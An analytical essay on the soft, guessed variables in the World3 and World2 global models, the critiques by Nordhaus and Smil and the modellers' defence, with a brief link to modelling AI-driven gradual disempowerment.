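# Soft Variables in the World3 Model: The Critiques, the Defence and the Lessons for Models of AI-Driven Disempowerment

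## World3 and the dispute over its numbers

World3 is a computer simulation of the world's population, economy and environment from 1900 to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it in the early 1970s for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) concluded from its results that the world would reach its limits within a hundred years if existing growth trends continued. They wrote that the most probable outcome was a rather sudden fall in both population and industrial capacity. The book has sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012). It also drew fierce criticism, much of it directed at the numbers in the model. Many of these were estimates, and hardly any measurements existed for some of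 them.

### From World2 to World3

The Club of Rome began in April 1968, when Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager, brought together thirty people from ten countries in Rome. They discussed what they called the predicament of mankind. By this they meant that poverty, environmental damage, unemployment, inflation and other problems make one another worse, while experts and governments examine them one at a time.

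In the summer of 1970 the Club met in Bern, and Jay Forrester attended as a guest. Forrester was an electrical engineer who had moved to MIT's school of management in 1956, where he developed system dynamics, a method for simulating how a system's internal structure shapes its behaviour over time. The method grew out of a puzzle at General Electric, whose appliance plants in Kentucky went through a three-year cycle of rising and falling employment. Forrester calculated by hand that the company's own rules for hiring and layoffs caused the cycle, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*. At Bern he offered to apply the method to the Club's problem, and he drafted a first model on the flight home. He refined it into World2 for the Club's visit to MIT a few weeks later, and published it in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*.

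The Club wanted a larger study. Forrester was busy with his work on cities and recommended a former doctoral student, Dennis Meadows, to lead it. Money was short until Eduard Pestel, one of the Club's leading members, secured $200,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation, as Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf (2026) recount in *History of the Club of Rome*. Project members Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the book.

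World3 kept the general plan of World2 and added detail. Forrester had treated the human population as a single quantity, but the Meadows team divided it into age groups so that only adults of childbearing age have children. According to the documentation for Wolfram's *World3*, a later software version, the team also separated industrial, service and agricultural investment, and let changes in technology affect resource use and pollution.

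### Stocks, flows, feedback and delay

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate that fills or drains it. Population is a stock in World3, with births flowing in and deaths flowing out. At every time step the computer updates each stock by the same rule:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

In 1970 the world had 3.6 billion people, and the population was growing by 2.1 percent, or about 76 million people, a year.

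A feedback loop forms when a stock affects its own flows. A positive loop reinforces change. The standard example is industrial capital (factories, machines, trucks), which produces output that includes new machines, and the larger stock of machines produces more output the next year. World industrial output was growing at about 7 percent a year in the mid-1960s, fast enough to double in ten years. A negative loop counteracts change. If 5 percent of a population of 10,000 dies each year and nobody is born, 500 people die in the first year but only 475 in the second, because fewer people remain.

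Delay is the time between a cause and its effect. A newborn needs about fifteen years before it can have children, so a population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after the average family has shrunk below replacement size. Pollutants also take time to pass through air, water and soil into food, and some carcinogens may take another 20 years to produce symptoms.

In *A Synopsis*, a summary of the book's 2004 edition, Meadows, Randers and Meadows say that overshoot requires rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in responding to that limit. The 1972 book gives the analogy of a blindfolded driver who steers by a passenger's instructions and can drive safely only at low speed. Overshoot turns into collapse when it also damages whatever supports the system. Deer without natural enemies, for example, can overgraze their range until the soil erodes and the land feeds fewer deer than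 before.

### The five sectors

World3 combines these elements in five sectors.

- **Population.** Births and deaths change the stock. Life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding, and desired family size responds to income with a lag of a generation or two.
- **Capital.** Investment adds to the stock and depreciation reduces it. Industrial output also has to supply farms, schools and hospitals with equipment.
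- **Agriculture.** The 1972 team put the world's potential farmland at 3.2 billion hectares at most, with roughly half already under cultivation. Capital can bring new land into use or raise yields, while erosion and cities take land away.
- **Non-renewable resources.** Oil, coal, iron and every other mineral form one generic stock, which can only fall.
- **Pollution.** A single stock stands for all long-lived, globally distributed pollutants, such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. Industry and farming add to it, and the environment renders it harmless only slowly.

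Growth comes from two positive loops, one through births and one through investment. Several negative loops work against them. More people means less food per person and eventually more deaths. More industry depletes the resource stock, so extraction takes up a growing share of capital. Industry also adds pollution, which lowers harvests and shortens lives. Because these restraints act late, growth can carry population and industry past the level the rest of the system can sustain.

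### Four scenarios

In the standard run, which later researchers call business as usual (BAU), the relationships of 1900 to 1970 hold until 2100. The curves broadly follow history up to 1970, when 95 percent of the resource stock is still in the ground. Exponential growth in use then depletes it quickly. The team assumed that extraction needs 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the stock is gone, and 60 percent once only a quarter remains, as Turner (2008) notes in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*. Eventually the capital left for investment no longer covers depreciation. Industry shrinks, and so do agriculture and services, which depend on it for fertilizer, energy and hospital equipment. Population keeps rising for a while and then falls, as hunger and poor health care raise the death rate. Turner places the collapse about midway through the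 21st century, though the 1972 team deliberately left the vertical scales off the graph and called the exact timing "not meaningful".

World3 still projects collapse if the world holds twice the resources the team assumed. The standard run starts from a 250-year supply at 1970 rates of use. The second scenario, BAU2, doubles that stock, and the collapse comes instead from pollution, which overwhelms the environment's capacity to absorb it. Doubling the stock adds little time because use keeps growing. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a steady rate g, the stock lasts ln(1 + gS)/g years. With growth of 4 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years and a 500-year supply about 76. World3 is more complicated than this formula, but in its 2004 version the doubling likewise lets industry grow only 20 years longer.

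Comprehensive technology (CT) is the optimists' scenario. The 1972 version doubles resources and adds four changes from 1975: recycling cuts the need for new raw materials to a quarter, pollution per unit of output also falls to a quarter, land yields double, and every couple has perfect birth control. Growth still ends before 2100, when three crises coincide: overused land erodes, resources run low, and pollution rises again after an initial drop. In the milder 2004 version, industrial output starts to decline around 2040 because the technologies cost so much, but the population stays stable at just under eight billion. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) classes this as a moderate decline, not a collapse.

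This difference matters because the modellers' main defence was that the shape of a run hardly depends on its exact numbers. The comparison is not a clean test, because the 2004 run includes protection against soil erosion and lacks the perfect birth control of the 1972 run. The modellers had also added a new technology sector, as Nebel (2023) explains in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. Still, the same broad story about technology ends in collapse in one version and in a slow decline in the other.

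Population and output level off without a collapse only in the fourth scenario, the stabilized world (SW). This scenario adds social changes to the technology. Couples want two children on average, society holds industrial output per person near its 1975 level, and people prefer health and education to more material goods. Timing is critical. When the team postponed both the technology and the social changes from 1975 to 2000, the simulated world used about as many resources in those 25 years as it had used in 125 years with the 1975 start.

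### The books and their critics

Dennis Meadows launched *The Limits to Growth* in Washington on 2 March 1972. Nordhaus (1992) attributed the book's eager audience to worries about population and pollution and, from 1973, to soaring oil prices and faltering growth. The first reaction among academics was largely negative. In an essay also titled *The Limits to Growth*, Purvis recounts that several economists at Columbia University applied the maxim "Garbage In, Garbage Out" to the book in the *New York Times*.

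At that point outsiders had little to check, because the 1972 book contained none of World3's equations, whereas Forrester had printed all of World2 in *World Dynamics*. The World3 team published its equations in 1974 in a 637-page technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*. Purvis cites Walter Hecox's argument that this two-year gap weakened the study's scientific impact. The gap probably also hurt the debate, since people had formed their opinions by then.

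The two best-known critiques both appeared in 1973 but had different targets. The economist William Nordhaus criticised World2, the model in Forrester's book, in *World dynamics: measurement without data* (1973). Bardi, an Italian chemist who has defended the *Limits* study, considers that the attack broadly included World3 as well. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*. A group at the University of Sussex criticised World3 in *Models of doom* (Cole, Freeman and colleagues, 1973), published in Britain as *Thinking about the Future*.

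Later accounts often fail to separate criticisms of World2 from criticisms of World3. The Meadows team rebuilt the population and capital sectors for World3, so an objection to a particular World2 equation may not hold for it, but objections to the general practice of guessing at relationships apply to both models.

Three of the original authors revised the study twice. *Beyond the Limits* (1992) used a version called World3-91, and *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004) used World3-03, which also has an index of human welfare and a measure of humanity's ecological footprint. The main conclusions stayed the same, and *American Scientist* describes the changes to the model as subtle.

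### When is a guess acceptable?

The original World3 has about 150 equations. Only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows, and these follow strict accounting rules. Population, for instance, can change only through births and deaths. The others describe influences, such as the effect of health services on life expectancy, and no conservation law restricts their form. The model needs more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, which have to come from knowledge of the real world.

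That knowledge was uneven, and Meadows and colleagues were open about it. They had figures on steel and copper consumption for the link between income and resource use, and surveys for the link between income and desired family size. They had almost no data on how global pollution affects human lifespan, so they used what they called a "best guess". They argued that leaving the effect out would be a worse error, because some effect surely exists. They also found that other guesses did not substantially change the model's behaviour mode (growth, levelling off, or overshoot and collapse).

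Neither reason settles the matter. A guess can be better than nothing and still be too weak to support a recommendation that societies stop growing. A relationship that has little effect when modellers vary it alone may matter a great deal when several others are wrong. How much a wrong number matters also depends on what the model is for. The team said that its graphs were not predictions, and if that is so, a wrong number does damage only if it changes the shape of the curves. But the same book states that growth "will certainly stop within the next century" if the present system does not change, and American Scientist objects that a model offered as a guide to painful policies has to meet a high standard of rigor.

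The dispute over World3 raises the question of when a guessed number in a world model is acceptable and when it is a defect. The answer also matters for recent models of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. Human influence has no agreed unit of measurement, but anyone who simulates its decline still has to put a number on it.

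## Table functions and soft variables

The harm from a guessed number in World3 depends on where it enters the calculation. Many guesses enter through table functions, which are curves the modellers defined by listing a few points. The population sector alone has 17 table functions, and the most disputed ones determine life expectancy.

### How a table function works

A table function turns one variable of the model into another. The modeller lists output values for evenly spaced inputs, and the computer joins neighbouring points with straight lines. For an input x between two listed inputs x₁ and x₂, whose outputs are y₁ and y₂, the result is

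y = y₁ + (x − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁) × (y₂ − y₁)

A table function returns the value at the nearest end point when its input falls outside the listed range. WorldDynamics' *Source code documentation* gives this rule for a recent version of the model in the programming language Julia, and the rule matches the TABHL function in DYNAMO, the language of the original. An output that scales a normal value up or down is called a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 leaves the normal value unchanged, and a multiplier of 0.5 halves it.

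The flat ends are assumptions too. World3's table for the damage that pollution does to soil stops at 30 times the 1970 pollution level, so pollution at 85 times that level degrades the soil no faster than pollution at 30 times. Flat ends also explain what American Scientist describes as a clamp that keeps life expectancy between 20 and 80 years. In the equations WorldDynamics lists, the tables that convert life expectancy into death rates run from 20 to 80 years, so a calculated life expectancy of 12 produces the same death rates as one of 20.

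### Life expectancy, worked through

World3 calculates life expectancy as a normal value times four multipliers:

life expectancy = 28 years × food × health services × pollution × crowding

The baseline lifespan of 28 years comes from the 1974 technical report, and Wolfram uses the same figure. It applies when all four multipliers equal 1. The food multiplier is 1 at 230 kilograms of food per person per year, the subsistence level in World3, and the health multiplier is 1 when there are no health services. So 28 years is roughly the lifespan of people with just enough to eat and no medicine.

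An example is a world of six billion people in which each person gets 460 kilograms of food, $40 of health services and $400 of industrial output a year. Food is at twice subsistence, for which the table gives a multiplier of 1.2. Health services at $40 give 1.6 on the later and higher of World3's two health curves. The crowding multiplier is 1.05 and comes from two more tables, one for the urban share of the population and one for the effect of urban life at a given level of industry. Without pollution, life expectancy would be 28 × 1.2 × 1.6 × 1.05, or 56.4 years.

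The input to the pollution multiplier is an index of persistent pollution relative to its 1970 level. The middle column below shows the published curve. The right-hand column shows a redrawn version that keeps falling above an index value of 50 at the same rate as between 30 and 50, instead of bending downwards.

| Pollution index | Published multiplier | Redrawn multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
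| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

At an index of 25, both curves give 0.96, and life expectancy is 54.2 years. At 85, the published curve gives 0.475, halfway between 0.55 and 0.40, and life expectancy falls to 26.8 years. The redrawn curve gives 0.675 and 38.1 years. According to World3's mortality tables, about 43 of every 1,000 children under 15 die each year at the lower life expectancy, compared with about 27 at the higher one.

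No measurement available in the early 1970s could have shown which of the two curves was right. The index was defined as 1 in 1970 and the table runs to 100, so all the history the team could observe lay in the first hundredth of the axis, where the multiplier is between 1 and 0.999.

The redrawn curve may still matter less than the example suggests, because the example holds food constant. In the full model, pollution also ruins farmland, and it does so much earlier. At an index of 20, pollution directly reduces life expectancy by only 3 percent, but it destroys 30 percent of soil fertility a year. If damaged soil takes eight years to recover, which is World3's figure when people perceive food to be at subsistence, loss and recovery balance when fertility is at 1 / (1 + 0.3 × 8), or 29 percent of its undamaged level. Yields fall in proportion, and so does the food multiplier once food is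 below subsistence. People in the simulation would starve long before pollution reached the upper end of the lifespan curve. The soil curve has just four points (0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), and these round values also look like judgement. It has attracted less attention than the lifespan curve, but it probably has more influence on the course of a pollution crisis.

### Multiplied errors

Because World3 multiplies the four effects, errors in them compound. If each multiplier is 10 percent too low, the product is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, of its correct value, and a life expectancy of 54.2 years becomes 35.6. If each is 10 percent too high, the product is 46 percent too high and the result is 79.3 years. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a typical error of 10 percent in each multiplier would produce a typical error of about √4 × 10, or 20 percent, in the product. But a single team drew all these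 curves, and a team that expects trouble could easily bias them all in the same direction.

World3 multiplies the effects on life expectancy, but American Scientist points out that the team could have added them, and that the results can differ dramatically. If health services fell to zero, a sum would lose only their contribution, whereas a multiplier of zero would reduce life expectancy to zero. World3's health table avoids this extreme because it starts at 1. Only the food multiplier can reach zero, which makes sense because people can't live without food. The choice also matters in less extreme cases. At a pollution index of 60, the multiplier removes a quarter of life expectancy, which is 7 years for a population that would otherwise live to 28 and 17.5 years for one that would live to 70. In an additive version, both would lose the same number of years. Nobody had evidence on which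 version is right at such levels of pollution.

### A curve with data behind it

World3's curve for services is much better grounded. It relates industrial output per person to the amount of services per person, such as health care and education, that a society aims for. At $200 of industrial output the target is $300 of services, at $400 it is $640, and at $1,600 it is $2,000. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) plots the Meadows team's observations around this curve, which makes it possible to calculate how widely the data scatter at each point. Critics of the curve can use the same observations to draw a better one.

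Even here the team had to interpret the data, because the observations record how much service output people had, while the target curve represents how much they want. World3 puts 10 percent of industrial output into services when actual services match the target, and 20 percent when they are at half the target. The data support the target curve only if societies had, on average, the services they were aiming for.

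The pollution multiplier is not based on any such scatter of observations. Heath and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which samples a model's inputs at random, and assigned a margin of error to every input. They could not calculate one for parameters that rested on intuition or a single source, so they used a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percent and called such values "essentially arbitrary". That margin is small for the pollution curve, since the redrawn version lies 42 percent above the published one at an index of 85.

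### Four ways for a number to be soft

Critics tend to call all the weak numbers in World3 soft or arbitrary, but the weaknesses differ in kind and so do the remedies.

The persistent pollution index is soft because pollution as a whole has no unit. World3 calculates the industrial part by multiplying resource use by 0.02 (the fraction that ends up as persistent material), an emission factor of 0.1 and a toxicity index of 10, according to Wolfram's *PPoll_Gen_Ind*. Only the product of these constants affects the result. A toxicity index of 5 with an emission factor of 0.2 would give the same pollution, so the toxicity index cannot be identified from data on total pollution. World3 then divides the accumulated stock by its 1970 level, which removes the invented unit. It is still hard to say what 30 times the pollution of 1970 would be like, because a world with 30 times as much mercury would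 differ greatly from one with 30 times as much pesticide. Later researchers have had to use a measured series as a proxy for the index.

The resource stock has a different problem, which is that it adds together unlike materials. People can weigh iron ore and count barrels of oil, but a total for coal, diamonds and building stone depends on how much weight each is given. World3 expresses the total in years of use at the 1970 rate. This is reasonable as long as the mix of materials stays roughly constant, but it hides large differences between them. By the 1972 book's figures, known silver reserves would last 16 years at the rate of use at the time, and known chromium reserves about 420.

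The effect of crowding on life expectancy in World3 is a guess. Statisticians can count city dwellers and deaths, but it is much harder to say how many deaths city life causes, since cities also have more clinics and more money. In the model, the urban share rises with total population and reaches 58 percent at eight billion people. A second table turns this share into a gain or loss of lifespan. At that population, city life adds about 6 percent to life expectancy when industrial output is $400 per person and subtracts about 12 percent when it is $1,600. The effect changes from a gain to a loss between $800 and $1,000. Even the direction of the effect is open to dispute, which is a more basic uncertainty than a slope that may be somewhat too steep.

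Other soft numbers represent what people want or believe. In World3, the social norm for family size falls by 40 percent as industrial output per person rises from the poorest level to $800, and stays constant above that. If couples' income drops 20 percent below its recent average, they want half as many children as the norm. They also have more births to make up for children they expect to lose, 40 percent more if they believe life expectancy is 30 years and 10 percent more if they believe it is 60. World3 has no independent information on these beliefs, so it uses actual life expectancy with a delay, which assumes that people perceive changes in it accurately after a lag.

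Norms and beliefs may be easier to measure than some other quantities. Researchers can ask people how many children they want, and the Meadows team had surveys on that question. But surveys cannot show how the answers will change under conditions that nobody has lived through. *Groping in the dark* (1982), a book by Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann about the first decade of global models, reprints the team's explanation that World3 includes only the shifts in values that industrialization had brought in the previous hundred years or so. Users can impose other values through switches in the program. The stabilized-world scenario uses one to override the family-size tables with a single number, two children.

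Many variables are soft in more than one way. The pollution index, for example, has no unit and combines unlike substances, and its effect on lifespan is a guess. Better monitoring of mercury and pesticides would improve the index but would not reduce the uncertainty about the shape of the lifespan curve.

### How the modellers graded their numbers

The modellers' best-known admission about their numbers also comes from *Groping in the dark*. The book grew out of a conference at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, for which the teams behind seven global models answered the same questionnaire. Donella Meadows answered for World2 and World3. Her answers gave her views and those of Dennis Meadows, but Forrester and the rest of the MIT team did not review them.

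She was asked which aspects of the model she trusted most and least. She had great confidence in the basic conclusion that the world system is unstable, and relatively great confidence in the structure of feedback loops. Her confidence in the numbers was mixed. She sorted them into three groups: well-known physical or biological constants, social statistics that were quite likely to change, and "pure guesses that are perhaps only of the right order of magnitude" (page 129). This was franker than most of what the team's opponents were told in the 1970s, but she did not list which numbers belong to which group. Some are easy to place: the time children take to reach age fifteen is a constant, the services curve summarises statistics, and the effect of heavy pollution on lifespan is a guess. For many others, readers have to look for the data in the technical report.

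She was just as open about the limits to growth. She called the numbers for the planet's capacity "fairly uninformed estimates", because nobody knew what that capacity was or which limit would be reached first. Besides the potential farmland and the 250-year resource stock, the standard run assumes a maximum yield of 6,000 kilograms per hectare, three times the world average in 1970. It also assumes that nature can make harmless 25 times as much persistent pollution a year as it did in 1970. Meadows and colleagues report her claim that such estimates can vary by at least a factor of ten in either direction without changing the general conclusions. If true, this would answer much of the criticism, but it is a claim about how the whole model behaves, so only tests of the whole model can support it.

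The assumptions that worried her most involved capital, investment and labour, on which economists had long gathered statistics, rather than soft variables. She found three assumptions both dubious and influential enough to be of concern. The first was that the ratio of industrial capital to output is constant, which rules out diminishing returns. The second was that industry invests only what is left after other uses of output, and the third was that labour has little effect on production. A model can evidently be most vulnerable where its variables are easiest to measure, so a critic who looks only for unmeasured quantities may miss the weakest points.

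She also used "sensitive" in an unusual way. Her team called a parameter sensitive only if changing it altered the policy conclusions. A change that moved world population in 2000 by 25 percent did not count if the system still overshot and the same policies still stabilised it. Critics who called World3 sensitive often meant that its numerical results changed, so the two sides could disagree about what the same run showed.

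### Smil's objection to lumping

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who writes about energy and the environment, knew DYNAMO well enough to go through the model line by line. In *Limits to Growth Revisited*, Smil (2005) objected above all to the single variable for pollution. His example was sulphur dioxide from a coal-fired power station. The gas may stay in the air for only minutes before rain carries it onto a field, where the sulphur can help the crop. Or it may travel 1,000 kilometres and further acidify an already acidic lake. He argued that one rate of generation and one rate of absorption cannot describe even this one pollutant, let alone radioactive waste, DDT, lead, benzene and the effluent of sugar factories all at once.

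The University of Leeds course notes *Limits To Growth* quote a similar complaint from Smil about resources. He found it meaningless to put liquid oil and phosphate rock in one stock, because oil is relatively limited but can be replaced by other energy sources, while phosphate rock is immensely abundant but has no substitute.

Parts of Smil's critique do not apply to World3. The model's pollution stock covers only long-lived, globally distributed substances, so sulphur dioxide and sugar waste do not belong in it. A separate table represents air pollution by lowering crop yields once industrial output exceeds ten times its 1970 level. Smil also wrote that the lifespan multiplier removes a fixed number of years, but it removes a fraction. The table he singled out as indefensible, in which pollution multiplies the death rate, belongs to World2.

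That last mix-up shows how differently two related teams drew the same relationship. In the World2 table, as Smil reports it, the death rate doubles when pollution reaches 20 times the reference level and rises sixfold at 45 times. In World3, an index of 20 lowers life expectancy by 3 percent and an index of 45 lowers it by 12.5 percent. In a population of constant size, these reductions would raise the death rate by about 3 and 14 percent. The comparison is rough, since World2's index covers all pollution and World3's only the persistent kind. Still, the Meadows team started from Forrester's model and drew a far milder curve, which suggests that the evidence did little to constrain either curve.

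Smil's central point does apply to the substances World3 includes. Mercury, asbestos and radioactive isotopes harm people in different ways and disappear at very different rates, if they disappear at all. World3 gives the whole mixture one half-life, which lengthens as pollution builds up.

Meadows (1972) had already replied to this kind of objection in *The Limits to Growth*, arguing that how much detail a model needs depends on the question. Someone who throws a ball straight up can be certain that it will slow, stop and fall without knowing the wind or the force of the throw, but needs to know both to predict how high it will go. World3 was for questions of the first sort, about the behaviour mode, and one population, one resource and one class of pollutants were enough. The team also expected each separate resource to follow the same general pattern at its own level and rate.

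The book illustrates the pattern with a more detailed model of a single resource with a 400-year supply at current use, such as chromium. This model includes prices, mining technology and substitution. Use grows, peaks as costs rise, and falls to zero after 125 years. Doubling the reserves extends this to only 145 years. So the rise and fall do not depend on World3's crude treatment of resources, at least for one material with growing demand.

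The argument is weaker when it moves from one material to all of them. By the book's own calculation, if use kept growing at the rates of the time, known reserves of silver would last 13 years, copper 21, aluminium 31 and chromium 95. Larger reserves would delay all these dates but not make them coincide. The sum of many rises and falls that peak decades apart can be a long plateau instead of a single peak. In the chromium run, other materials also replace chromium in 60 percent of its original uses. World3 has a single resource with no substitute, so it can represent such a switch only indirectly. The resulting error could go in either direction, because staggered shortages would give an economy time to adapt, but a shortage of one irreplaceable material could do great damage while most of the total was still in the ground. In the ball analogy, the missing details affect only the height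 of the throw, but with resources they may also affect the shape of the path.

### What "arbitrary" should mean

A number in a model is arbitrary, with respect to a particular conclusion, if another value would be equally defensible on the evidence and would change that conclusion. This definition separates harmful guesses from harmless ones. In much of the dispute, "arbitrary" means little more than "not measured", which is too broad to be useful because every model that looks a century ahead contains numbers for conditions that nobody has observed.

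Both conditions are necessary. The toxicity index of 10 meets the first but not the second, since changing it and adjusting the emission factor to match leaves the results unchanged. A well-measured constant may strongly influence the results, but it is not arbitrary if the evidence supports only one value. The upper end of the lifespan curve clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether hunger has already reduced the population by the time pollution gets that high, which can be checked only by running the whole model. PyWorld3 (*The World3 model revisited in Python*) keeps the tables in a file that users can edit before running the simulation.

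The definition refers to a particular conclusion because the same number can be arbitrary for one conclusion and not for another. The 250-year resource stock is the clearest example. Nobody knew the true figure, and twice as much was a defensible estimate. Doubling the stock, as in BAU2, changes the cause of the collapse from resource depletion to pollution, so the figure is arbitrary for the conclusion that the world will run short of resources first. The collapse still happens, so doubling the stock does not show that the figure is arbitrary for the conclusion that unchecked growth ends in collapse, though some other defensible change might.

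People will disagree about which choices are defensible. For physical limits, Donella Meadows suggested taking high and low estimates from groups known for their optimism or pessimism. She mentioned the Hudson Institute, a think tank that expected growth to continue, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned of mass famine. A modeller would then run World3 with both sets of numbers. The same method would work for table functions, provided that the modeller changed several curves at once.

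## Nordhaus and the charge of measurement without data

William Nordhaus, then a young economist at Yale University, attacked Forrester's World2 model in the *Economic Journal* in 1973. He counted 43 variables connected by 22 non-linear relationships and several linear ones, and wrote that "not a single relationship or variable" came from data or empirical studies. Bardi's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018) quotes this passage and part of the 1974 reply by Forrester, Low and Mass. Nordhaus also compared some of the relationships with evidence and tried alternatives.

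### Where World2's numbers came from

The 22 non-linear relationships are table functions. Each has at least five points, so Forrester had to choose more than a hundred numbers for the curves alone. Nordhaus complained that *World Dynamics* cited no scientific study to support them.

Forrester was open about how he worked. He argued that everyone uses mental models of companies and countries, and that a computer model at least makes its assumptions explicit. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) reports that he also invited people who had a better model to publish it in the same detail. These are fair replies to critics who rely on intuition, but they don't show whether World2 is accurate enough to act on.

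Nordhaus said that most scientists would want evidence for either a model's assumptions or its predictions, while Forrester seemed content with "subjective plausibility". According to Hecox, Forrester did make one such check, running World2 from 1900 to 1970 to make sure that it followed historical patterns. Bardi adds that both world models used historical data for calibration, and that the modellers left these data off their graphs only for clarity.

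But the check covered only a small part of each curve. Forrester scaled living standards, crowding and pollution so that each is about 1 in 1970. He could therefore check the curves against history only up to about 1, while the tables for crowding run to 5 and those for pollution to 60. Most of the resource stock was also still in the ground in 1970. The decline World2 projects depends on conditions outside the range he could check.

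Bardi compares Forrester with Newton, who also proposed a law first and tested it against observations afterwards. The comparison supports the order in which Forrester worked, but not the strength of his evidence. Newton's law of gravitation has one constant, and astronomers could test it on every planet. Forrester's World2 model has more than a hundred adjustable numbers, which could be tested only on one world with 70 years of fairly smooth growth.

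### Income, births and deaths

Nordhaus paid most attention to population. He plotted birth rates against gross national product (GNP) for several countries and added a curve that he labelled as Forrester's assumption, which did not fit the data. He told Oltmans (1974), in an interview in *On Growth*, that Forrester assumed population grows faster as people get richer, while almost every empirical study had found the opposite. A population that always expands with income eventually uses up any gain in output, so the only long-run state is one in which everybody is close to starvation.

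World2's equations show where the curve came from. Forrester started with 40 births a year per 1,000 people and multiplied this by four factors, one each for living standards, food, crowding and pollution. He calculated deaths in the same way from a normal rate of 28 per 1,000. When only the material standard of living changes and the other three multipliers stay at 1, the equations give these results:

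| Material standard of living (1970 = 1) | Births per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 84 | −3.6% |
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | 1.4% |

In World2, births fall as people get richer, but deaths fall faster, so the population grows faster. Nordhaus was therefore right about the direction of the effect, but nearly all of the increase in growth occurs below the 1970 standard of living. Above that level, the growth rate barely changes, and it falls slightly at the highest standards of living. The conflict with the evidence is clearest for rich countries. Nordhaus pointed out that the population of the United States was close to levelling off, whereas World2 gives a rich society growth of 1.4 percent a year if nothing else changes.

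Forrester and colleagues answered that Nordhaus had taken one relationship out of an equation that multiplies several, held the others constant, and compared the result with data from a world in which they all varied. Suppose living standards and crowding both double. World2's crowding multipliers are then 0.9 for births and 1.2 for deaths. Births come to 40 × 0.85 × 0.9, or 30.6 per 1,000, and deaths to 28 × 0.7 × 1.2, or 23.5. Population growth drops from 1.2 to 0.7 percent a year even though living standards have doubled. When Forrester and his colleagues ran the complete model and plotted its birth rate against GNP, the curve broadly followed the historical pattern. Bardi reports that a later re-examination by Myrtveit reached the same conclusion.

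This reply succeeds as an answer to the graph. The effect of income with everything else held constant can differ in size, and even in direction, from the pattern in raw data, so the graph did not show that World2 contradicts the evidence.

This does not mean that the evidence supports World2. In the example above, growth slows because crowded people have fewer children and die sooner, whereas Nordhaus thought that affluence itself slows growth. Income, crowding and pollution had all risen together, so the data Nordhaus plotted fit both explanations and could not separate the effects of the three. But the explanations imply very different futures. If a society gets rich while keeping crowding and pollution in check, its population keeps growing in World2 but levels off if Nordhaus is right. Comparing crowded and sparsely populated rich countries might have helped to decide between the two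 explanations.

### Production, technology and prices

Nordhaus also objected to the way World2 calculates output. He wrote that in the model, doubling the number of blast furnaces and ore fields would quadruple pig iron production, whereas economists would normally expect it to double.

Bardi dismisses this as another case of looking at one equation in isolation, and says that its interactions with the rest of the model ensure correct results. This defence is weaker here than it was for births. World2 multiplies capital by a factor for the resources that remain, and this factor is 0.5 when half of them are left and 1 when all are. Doubling both capital and remaining resources over that range does quadruple output. Resources can only shrink during a run, so the quadrupling never occurs, but the same equation means that once half the resources are gone, the same factories produce half as much.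 If output only doubled when both inputs doubled, losing half of one input would normally reduce output by less than half. Lower output also leaves less to invest in new capital, which reduces output further. Forrester could have argued that the factor represents the rising difficulty of extraction, which is a real effect, but its size was a guess, and it made the decline steeper.

Nordhaus also objected that World2 has no technological progress. He told Oltmans that economists had measured the growth of output per unit of input over the previous hundred years and found rates between 1.5 and 3 percent a year, whereas the rate in World2 is zero. The model has no prices or politics, so firms do not economise or recycle when a material runs short. In his 1973 paper, Nordhaus described the people in the model as "a population of insentient beings" (quoted in Cassen and Cointe, 2022, *From The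 Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*).

Nordhaus then changed these assumptions. He used a simplified version of World2 because he thought the full model was practically impossible to understand. When population stayed constant or declined slightly, people in the model became richer than ever before. Cassen and Cointe report that modest changes to the rate of technical progress could also prevent the collapse, as the Sussex group found too.

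The technology result weakened the modellers' case more than the population result did. Forrester and the Meadows team agreed that population growth should stop, so a run in which it stops and people prosper does not contradict them. The population result also does not carry over directly to World3, where growth ends before 2100 in the comprehensive technology scenario even though every couple has perfect birth control.

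That scenario does not adequately answer the objection about technology, though, because its improvements happen only once. Resource use per unit of output drops to a quarter in 1975 and then stays there. Progress of 1.5 percent a year would take 92 years to achieve the same reduction, so the modellers were generous at first. But steady progress would continue to reduce resource use after that, while the scenario allows no further reduction. Both sides simply assumed an answer to the empirical question of whether technology can keep improving at such a rate for centuries.

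### How far the charge applies to World3

World2 was the only model whose equations Nordhaus could read in 1973, but he told Oltmans that the Meadows team had made the same assumption about income and population. That was at best half right, because desired family size in World3 falls as income rises. Better food and health care still reduce deaths in the model, as they do in World2 and in reality.

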